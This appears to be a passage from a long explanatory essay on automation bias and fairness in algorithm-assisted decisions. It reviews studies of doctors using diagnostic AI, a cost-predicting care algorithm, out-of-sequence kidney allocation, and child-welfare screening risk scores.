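| 90% of cases | 50% |
| 99% of cases | 8% |

With the best of these AI systems, a doctor will be most accurate if she accepts the AI's advice whenever she disagrees with it, but she will then catch none of its errors. To do better, she needs stronger evidence than her own disagreement that a particular output is wrong, such as a fact the AI did not have. So doctors who accept wrong advice are not always being careless.

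Wrongly clearing a patient is often a rarer error than raising a false alarm, because most people who have a scan are healthy. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose that software detects 95% of them and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 scans, it will raise 117 alarms, 98 of them false, and clear 883 people, one of whom has an aneurysm. A radiologist who uses it every day will learn to doubt its alarms and trust it when it finds nothing. Many of the readers in the aneurysm study already assumed the software was designed to miss very little, and worried little about what it might have missed.

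Experiments do not reproduce these conditions, because studying errors this rare would require thousands of cases. The AI was wrong about 13% of the images in the study by Bernstein and colleagues, 30% of the main set in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and half the cases in the chatbot trial. A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 but again planted errors in three of six cases. Participants who see this many errors may become suspicious, so doctors using a reliable system may catch a smaller share of its errors. But doctors may also check more carefully when a real patient could be harmed.

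A more accurate system can be much safer even if doctors catch none of its mistakes. If an AI is wrong about 300 of 1,000 patients and doctors catch half of the errors, 150 errors remain. If it is wrong about 10 and doctors catch none, only 10 remain, but having a doctor make the final decision does not protect those 10 patients.

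## What doctors' overrides do to fairness between patients

If a tool is wrong more often about one group of patients, automation bias can make care less fair as well as less accurate. Doctors may instead notice the tool's bias and correct it. They can also create a disparity when the tool has none, by accepting its advice more readily for some patients than for others. Medical studies offer evidence on all three possibilities, though the one clear attempt to measure a correction found a very small one.

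### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

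The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and doctors' biased perceptions of Black patients.

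Suppose a man and a woman each have four chronic illnesses. He sees specialists regularly, and his care costs $9,000 a year. She can't easily get time off work and misses appointments, and her care costs $7,200. She is just as ill as he is, but an algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost will place her below him, even if it predicts both costs perfectly.

Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the bias. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients cost slightly more than care for white patients ($35,541 against $34,059). The bias appeared only when the researchers compared scores with health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This problem is called label bias, and it also arises when a court tool predicts arrests instead of crimes.

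### How much of the bias doctors removed

The score did not fully determine who enrolled. The program automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th, it sent information from medical records and insurance claims to the patient's doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit. Doctors could therefore have corrected much of the error in the ranking by choosing the sickest among patients with similar scores.

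Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with those other rules would have chosen. Each rule selects the same number of patients, 1.3% of the sample. The "sickest" patients are those with the most predicted chronic illnesses.

| Who gets the places | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
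| Random choice among patients with the same score | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest among patients with the same score | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Sickest patients, whatever their score | 29.2% | 7.6% |
| Patients with the highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |

The share of Black patients among those enrolled was 0.9 percentage points higher than it would have been if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the share by 8.6 points, so doctors achieved only about a tenth of the possible increase. They also did no better than random choice at finding sick patients of any race.

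These figures may make the doctors look somewhat worse than they deserve. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. A doctor might also prefer a patient who would benefit from better-coordinated care to one with more illnesses. But the same kind of insurance records that the algorithm used contained the information needed for a much larger correction.

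Changing what the algorithm predicts did far more than the doctors' overrides. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess to 7,758, a cut of 84%. The 84% measures bias in the scores and the doctors' one-tenth concerns enrolment, so the two aren't directly comparable. On enrolment, the fairest comparison is between the 19.2% that doctors achieved and the 29.2% from choosing patients by predicted illness.

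The study's best-known estimate, which is larger still, is that removing the bias would raise the share of automatically identified patients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. But that calculation uses illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, which no algorithm or doctor could fully know in advance.

Predicting illness also has a drawback for a health system that mainly wants to save money. The 3% of patients with the highest predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, while the 3% with the highest predicted costs accounted for 16.5%.

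### Biased advice in mental-health emergencies

The care-management doctors mostly passed on a bias that was hard to see in any single case. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether clinicians would also pass on a much cruder bias. The researchers gave 438 clinicians in the United States and Canada summaries of eight calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. They told the clinicians to send either medical help or the police, and to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

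The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Some clinicians decided alone, while others had advice from a language model that was either even-handed or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("you should call for police help") or a flag that the call showed a risk of violence.

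The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means that clinicians treated the two groups alike. A ratio of 1.54 means that if they called the police for 30% of white men, they would do so for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation.

| Advice | African-American men, compared with white men | Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
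| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the two ratios for biased instructions differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain. Clinicians who showed no bias on their own became biased when they received instructions from a biased model. The 516 members of the public who took the same test reacted in much the same way, so medical experience gave little protection.

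Flags seem safer than instructions, but the evidence for this is stronger for religion than for race. The plausible range for African-American men is 1.06 to 2.25 with biased instructions and 0.76 to 1.65 with biased flags, so the two overlap a good deal. The evidence is clearer that clinicians followed flags less. The biased model's instructions to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so, while its flags had no detectable effect.

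Good advice also had less effect when it was given as a flag instead of an instruction. The unbiased model's instructions multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74, and its flags multiplied them by 1.57. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased model's flags because it raised so many. If so, clinicians might still follow flags from a model with a subtler bias.

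The finding that clinicians were unbiased without AI also warrants caution. The summaries stated race explicitly, which may have made people more careful to avoid bias. Indicating race through a name, voice or photograph might have produced a different result.

### Skin disease on light and dark skin

A tool can be equally accurate for two groups of patients and still widen the gap in how accurately doctors diagnose them. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, among others, from 39 countries. The doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin disease. They then saw an AI's suggestion and could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it.

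Without the AI, dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of photographs and primary-care doctors for 19%. Both were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin. They were also less likely to order a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a life-threatening cancer, if the patient had dark skin. But dermatologists were more likely to order one for dark-skinned patients with either of two common, harmless conditions.

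The AI was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, it raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. But it widened the gap in primary-care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin by 5 percentage points. The dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly.

Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. They might therefore accept more of an AI's wrong suggestions or reject more of its correct ones. Rejecting correct suggestions probably matters more, because when the AI was wrong, doctors dropped a correct leading diagnosis for its suggestion less than 2% of the time. A doctor who knows the Lyme disease rash as a red ring on pale skin may reject an AI's correct suggestion of Lyme on darker skin,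 where the rash can look brown or purple. Lack of practice seems to matter even without AI, since primary-care doctors who saw mostly white patients were 7 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

Because the average gain was 9 points, primary-care doctors probably diagnosed patients with dark skin better with the AI than without it, even though patients with light skin gained more. If so, a hospital that rejected the tool because it widened the gap would leave both groups with worse diagnoses.

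The screen layout affected accuracy, but the researchers detected no effect on the gap. Moving the button for adopting the AI's suggestion as the leading diagnosis from the top to the bottom lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by 12 percentage points among dermatologists and 7 among primary-care doctors.

### A more accurate model, with explanations

A later experiment found a smaller gap between skin tones when doctors used AI. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave 153 primary-care doctors 12 photographs each, mostly of four diseases that doctors are known to diagnose less accurately on dark skin. The researchers had trained their model to perform similarly across skin tones, but its accuracy still differed by 5.6 percentage points. They chose the photographs so that the model would be right about 79% of the time.

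With the AI, the doctors' share of correct leading diagnoses rose by about 21 percentage points, from 11.5%. The gap in accuracy between light and dark skin fell from 4.6 points to 2.9, but this narrowing is uncertain because the plausible range for the gap with the AI runs from 1.8 points in favour of dark skin to 7.6 points against it.

The experiment also doesn't show that the fairness constraint caused the improvement, because no doctor used a model without it. Accuracy may matter at least as much. Groh and colleagues had also tested a version of their AI that was right 84% of the time because they had secretly corrected most of its mistakes. According to Xu and colleagues, primary-care doctors' gap shrank with that version and grew with the ordinary one. A more accurate tool gives doctors fewer wrong suggestions to catch, which may help most where they know least.

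Xu and colleagues also varied the explanations shown with the AI's predictions. Accuracy rose least, by 17.7 points, with explanations written by a large language model, and most, by 25.8 points, with only a prediction and a confidence level, though this difference could be chance. Wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that clinicians catch the AI's errors by checking its predictions against their own training. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

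Some doctors saw the AI's prediction before making their own diagnosis and others saw it afterwards. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. But when doctors saw the prediction first, with a written explanation, the share who were right only in cases where the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. The abstract of the final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, is more cautious, saying only that showing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias" (Stanford University, *All Publications*). The main analysis doesn't separate the effects of explanations or order by skin tone, so neither has yet been shown to make diagnosis fairer.

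### The same chest pain in two patients

Doctors might also trust a chatbot's advice more for some patients than for others. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor who described feeling tired and short of breath after a walk. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The doctors answered four questions about risk and treatment, received advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

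| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

The advice helped about equally in both groups, so the gap between them barely changed. The direction of the gap was unexpected, because an earlier study with the same videos had found a bias against the Black woman. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that such bias may not be consistent.

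With one case and 25 doctors in each group, the trial can't rule out a modest difference in how doctors respond to advice. The patients differed in both race and gender, so if doctors were slower to accept the advice for Black patients but quicker to accept it for women, the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Kidneys offered out of order

Donated organs are an unusual case because the computed ranking follows policy as well as prediction. When a kidney from a deceased donor becomes available in the United States, a computer produces a "match run", which lists the eligible patients in order. Some of the inputs are predictive, such as an index of the kidney's quality. But the order also depends on factors such as medical urgency and distance, and the rules for combining them reflect a public decision about who should come first. Someone who departs from the list might be right about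 which patient would live longest with the kidney and still break that policy, so a good outcome for the recipient can't show that the override was fair.

Organ procurement organizations, the regional bodies that recover organs, are supposed to offer each organ to patients in the order of the list. If a hospital declines a kidney for one patient, the organization offers it to the next, and the kidney is still in sequence. The Alliance (2025), in a definition published for the national transplant network, calls an organ out of sequence when someone offers, accepts or transplants it in a way that departs from the match run and is inconsistent with the network's policy.

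Placing kidneys out of sequence used to be rare. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports 340 kidneys placed this way in 2020 (2.3% of the total) and 2,931 in 2023 (15.8%). ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* gives a 2024 figure of 4,595, or 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports the federal government's 2024 figure for all organs, which is 19%. The counts vary with the definition, and the transplant network settled on one for its official statistics only in June 2025. OPTN/SRTR planned to include the resulting figures in the 2025 edition of its annual data report.

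The usual justification for allocating a kidney out of sequence is lack of time. A kidney deteriorates outside the body, and if dozens of hospitals have refused it, continuing down the list may mean that nobody gets it. This explanation fits many cases. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, which covers 2022 and 2023, found that a third of out-of-sequence kidneys had already been refused at least 100 times, and that only 4.5% had never been refused.

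Other evidence suggests that organizations have become too quick to abandon the list. About 41% of the kidneys allocated out of sequence from 2020 to 2023 were in the better half for quality. Yu (2026) reports that the median position at which organizations abandoned the list moved from 393 to 28 as out-of-sequence allocation spread.

The proportion of donated kidneys discarded rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, according to Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), even though distributing kidneys out of sequence was meant to reduce waste. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* notes that organizations were also recovering more lower-quality kidneys and transporting organs farther, so even more might have been discarded without the practice.

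### Who gets passed over

Patients near the top of the list lose out when their hospitals aren't offered the kidney. Nearly all out-of-sequence kidneys in 2022 and 2023 went out as open offers, which let a hospital choose among its own patients. The recipients were more likely to be women, and more likely to be Asian, than the patients who were skipped. Hooper Lundy's summary of a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* also describes significant socioeconomic disparities.

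These differences don't show that anyone chose patients by race or income. The share of kidneys placed out of sequence ranged from 0% to 43% between procurement organizations, and a limited number of hospitals performed about a third of the transplants. A hospital that answers quickly and accepts difficult kidneys will get more of these offers, and its patients may differ from those elsewhere. As with Kentucky's bail judges, a gap between groups can come from differences between places. ConsultantLive describes a similar pattern for livers, where a small subset of hospitals benefits and others are bypassed.

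Hospitals also depart from the order when they use a kidney for a patient lower on the list. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* points out that the network does not track whether such choices were clinically necessary. A surgeon may pass over the first patient because the patient has an infection or because the surgeon prefers an easier case, and the national records don't show which.

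HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, has worked with the network since August 2024 to reduce out-of-sequence allocation, according to the agency's *September 2025 Update*. In February 2025, HRSA ordered the network to write a plan for better policies, clearer definitions and closer monitoring. In a May letter, HRSA said that out-of-sequence allocation did not comply with federal rules or the network's own policy. In July, it told the network that fairness means following the match sequence set by that policy. The government launched a public dashboard on 27 August to track how often organizations skip patients, and HRSA's *Modernization in Action* gives priority to work on new policies. These steps do not themselves set a new rule for when an organization may leave the list to save a kidney.

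## Child-protection screeners and faulty risk scores

For nearly a year and a half, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes showed wrong risk scores to the people who screened calls to the county's child-abuse hotline. Their decisions are a natural test of whether professionals follow a wrong score when the case is real. Researchers can plant wrong advice in written cases, but they can't ethically show child-protection workers false scores for real families.

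### How the county screens a call

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Its first version used county records on everyone named in a call, including earlier child-welfare reports, criminal history, public benefits and mental-health services. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years if it did investigate. Each model gave a score from 1 to 20, and workers saw only the highest score for any child in the family.

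*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), describes how calls are screened. A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family's records, recommends whether to investigate, and only then runs the tool. A supervisor reads the caseworker's report and the score, then makes the final decision. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case for "mandatory" investigation, but the supervisor can override the flag by documenting a reason. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the score, so the studies leave those calls out.

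### What the fault did to the scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what workers did while the risk tool was showing faulty scores. Some of the tool's queries to the county's databases wrongly returned zeros. If a family had three earlier reports on file, for example, the tool might count none of them and show a 12 instead of a 17, but a caseworker who opened the file would still see all three.

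The researchers reran the model on corrected data to find the score each family should have had. Most displayed scores were right or close to it, but some were much too high or much too low. A small part of the mismatch came from changes in the facts of a case after the call, rather than from the fault. For example, the county might later identify a different person as the abuser.

The analysis covers 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool arrived.

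| Cases workers saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases flagged as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases flagged only because of a wrong score | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, when it was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, when it was right or too high | about 30% |

Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a score between 11 and 15 understated the risk, they investigated about twice as often as for other families with the same displayed score. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of these families, compared with 15% of the others they visited, so the extra visits were not just the result of caution. When the score was too high, workers were less likely to investigate only if it was in the top range, and they still investigated more than half of the families flagged by mistake. Some of those visits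 may have been justified, since a family whose correct score is 17 is also high-risk.

A follow-up with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), used regression to account for other differences between cases. It too found that workers overrode most wrong scores appropriately, but they showed a slight automation bias when they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

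These results don't show that anyone noticed a mistake in the score. A worker who never looked at the score and judged every family from the file would also have seemed to correct it, because the file was accurate. In fact, among families who should have been flagged, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low.

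But workers did not ignore the tool altogether. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the families it would have flagged. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of the families it flagged, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They most likely used the score as one fact among several and gave it less weight when it conflicted with the case file. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault itself if the tool had shown the inputs behind each score, although they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the file.

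The study also uses the tool's corrected score as its standard, so it shows that workers could improve on a broken version of the tool but not that they could improve on a working one.

### Racial gaps under the algorithm and under the workers

After a review in 2022, the Associated Press raised the concern that tools like Allegheny's could entrench racial disparities in child welfare. Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They assumed that the county would then have investigated every child with a corrected score of 15 or more and nobody else.

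Soon after the researchers finished, the county told them that their data contained errors, such as several identification numbers for one child, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all their analyses on the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| | Original data | Corrected data |
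|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Workers with the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Workers before the tool: Black and white children investigated | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |
| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

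The main finding still holds in the corrected data, where the gap between Black and white children is 17.9 percentage points under the algorithm alone and 7.1 points under the workers. But the gap was only 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so workers seem to have kept the tool from widening the gap rather than used it to narrow the existing one.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether the tool itself affected the gap. Fogliato and colleagues found no effect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, found that introducing the tool reduced disparities. Two of those three researchers helped to develop the tool. The county introduced it everywhere at once, so all of these researchers have to separate its effect from whatever else changed in 2016.

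### What the workers said they were doing

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Several said they never considered a family's race, and one supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome." Most thought the tool scored families too high if they had used many public services and too low if they had not. A family with private insurance sees private therapists, and those visits do not appear in county records. Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies on average, so workers who give this contact less weight will reduce the racial gap without trying to.

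Five caseworkers treated race as a reason to doubt reports about Black families, because they believed that people report these families more readily, sometimes for nothing worse than swearing at a child.

Workers also knew about the allegation, which they thought the tool did not properly take into account. In one case the researchers observed, a family scored 20, the maximum, after a judge had asked the county to look into the family. The caseworker wanted to close the case because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. In another, the score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and untreated dental problems.

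The decisions fit these accounts, since workers departed from the score in both directions for both groups. In the original data, they declined to investigate 22% of all Black children and 18% of all white children despite a high score, and investigated about 13% of Black children and 19% of white children despite a lower one. But some of the explanations may have come after the fact, since the researchers showed the workers figures on the racial gap before asking how they made decisions fair, and the decisions were three to five years old by then.

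### Objections to simulating the algorithm alone

Nobody had proposed using the simulated rule. The county says it never relies on the tool alone to make decisions, and a rule that ignores the allegation would make obvious mistakes that any real system would have to prevent.

Its cutoff of 15 is also debatable. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers carried out. That was roughly true in the original data, but in the corrected data the algorithm would have had about 59% of Black and white children investigated, compared with 47% under the workers. Some of the difference between their racial gaps may therefore come from how many families each would investigate. The original study does report that workers had the smaller gap at every cutoff from 10 to 20, although the algorithm's gap at 15 was one of its largest.

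A smaller racial gap in investigation rates isn't necessarily fairer, either. If a larger share of Black children were in danger, equal investigation rates would leave some of them unprotected. To measure how much of the gap is unwarranted, we would need to know each group's true risk, which neither analysis estimates.

Accuracy is even harder to compare. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. This is worse than the usual selective labels problem, because the decision helps to cause the outcome. Only the county can remove a child, and it is much more likely to do so after an investigation. Suppose workers did not investigate a child whom the algorithm would have flagged for investigation. If the child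 was neither removed nor reported again in those periods, the algorithm's recommendation counts as an error, even though a visit might have uncovered abuse.

The accuracy result also reversed when the data were corrected. The algorithm went from 4.5 points more accurate than the workers to 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

Workers were judging whether a child was safe now, for instance whether there was food in the house, rather than trying to predict these outcomes. Several objected that a new report can come from a feuding ex-partner and is weak evidence of danger. The county had come to a similar view. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, reports that later versions of the tool predict only removal, because a high score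 for new reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The fault and the racial comparison both concern the first version, which the county replaced in 2018.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

A field experiment avoids most of these problems by measuring what happened to the children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised access to a similar tool in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home, but only for half the families. The score summarised family history and did not use the current allegation. The figures here come from the February 2026 version of the paper.

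Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index. All six fell, but none of the declines is significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that the tool protected children is encouraging but not strong.

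The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not do it by following the scores, since they investigated about 30% of cases with or without the tool, and no more of the high-scoring ones with it. Among children with the maximum score whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and only 0.1 above it with the tool. Workers who decided not to investigate these children were therefore more often right when they had seen the score. This comparison involves few children and narrowly misses statistical significance.

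Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody in their notes, and more often distinguished new events from old ones. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

The result on race is based on very few children. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. When teams had the tool, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest group in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Siblings share one decision, so the number of separate decisions was even smaller.

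Gaps in harm between groups also shrank, by 50% to 80%, but these changes could be due to chance. Earlier drafts reported them as highly significant because of a software error that has since been corrected.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Children did slightly better when workers used the tool than in the simulation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did.

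*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of team discussions in Douglas County, another Colorado county. Workers disregarded middling scores and focused on very high or very low ones, much as one of Esthappan's bail judges did. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too heavily on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed a decision to match it. They showed no opposition to algorithms in principle.

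### What screeners have that bail judges lack

Riley points out that overrides seem to help in child welfare, while judges' overrides can disadvantage Black defendants. No study has tested one setting under the conditions of the other, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

Screeners could check the score against both the call and the records behind the score. Allegheny's caseworkers also formed a view before they saw the score, which is one of the conditions for catching an error. Extra facts alone are probably not enough, since the 62 bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a written report and most still did worse than their algorithm.

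Colleagues may matter more. In Allegheny a second person reviews every case, and in Colorado about five people discuss it until they agree. A judge who overreacts to an out-of-state address has no colleague to question the decision. Grimon and Mills found larger gains in fairness on some measures when teams were bigger, though they did not assign team sizes at random. Time probably explains less than one might expect. About three-quarters of the Colorado discussions took under 15 minutes, which is longer than a typical bail hearing but still short.

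Screening offices also have a limited number of investigators. Sending one to a low-risk family leaves fewer for everyone else, so screeners have a reason to compare families with each other. By contrast, a judge who becomes nervous after a violent crime can detain more people.

Part of the contrast may come from how researchers measured success. The study of 62 judges used defendants' later conduct to compare the judges' choices with those of a working algorithm. The Allegheny study tested whether workers could avoid being misled by a malfunctioning one, and bail judges might be able to do the same.

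The screeners' advantage may also depend on having learned to screen calls before the tool existed, as the Allegheny workers had. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people trained after it was introduced would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without scores. That study did not test wrong scores, but workers who stay closer to the score are less likely to correct a wrong one.

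## Changing what the decision-maker sees

A hospital can set up its software so that doctors commit to a view before they see the advice, as Allegheny's caseworkers do before they see a score. It can also attach a warning to doubtful advice, withhold some advice, or use an algorithm that predicts something different. In most tests of these changes, doctors have worked through written cases. There is more theory than evidence about how the changes would affect judges.

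### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer is better placed to notice when the AI is wrong, but she may also cling to her own answer when the AI is right. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctor-first and AI-first diagnosis with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases and marking scheme came from the first chatbot trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had brought no clear gain.

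This time GPT-4 had built-in instructions for working with a doctor. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then kept or changed them. The system could also compare the doctor's diagnoses with its own and briefly critique each one.

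Doctors scored 75% on average before they saw the AI's answer, 82% when they saw it after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance. Its margin of error runs from a 1.7-point advantage for doctors who answered first to a 7.6-point advantage for those who saw the AI first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 16 points.

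This doesn't show that committing first is a bad idea. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI was more accurate than the doctors, so anything that made doctors follow it more would tend to raise their scores. Suppose both are right in 70 of 100 cases, only the AI is right in 20, only the doctor is right in 5, and both are wrong in 5. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in 80% of disagreements gets 87 cases right. One who commits first and adopts it in 60% gets 84, although she avoids more of the AI's errors. If the 20 and the 5 were swapped, making the doctor more accurate than the AI, the doctor who commits first would get 81 right and the one who sees the AI first would get 78. The order made no significant difference to accuracy in Xu and colleagues' skin-disease experiment either.

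The trial also found a problem with asking the AI second. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them first, but only 3% of the time when it had answered first. This happened even though the AI was instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly counting her own opinion twice. The obvious remedy is to have the software generate its answer from the case alone and show it only after the doctor has committed to hers.

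Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gain that the earlier trial did not find. That may be right, but only 8% of their doctors were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline also comes from the doctors' first answers, and their second look at each case might have helped a little even without AI.

### Warnings and confidence signals

A good warning makes doctors doubt wrong advice without making them doubt right advice, so a test of a warning should measure both effects. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures both responses for advice in general. With a language model's help, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician's unaided answer was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician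 was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 35.4% of the time.

The best test of a warning comes from the Lahore researchers who had earlier planted errors in GPT-4o's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

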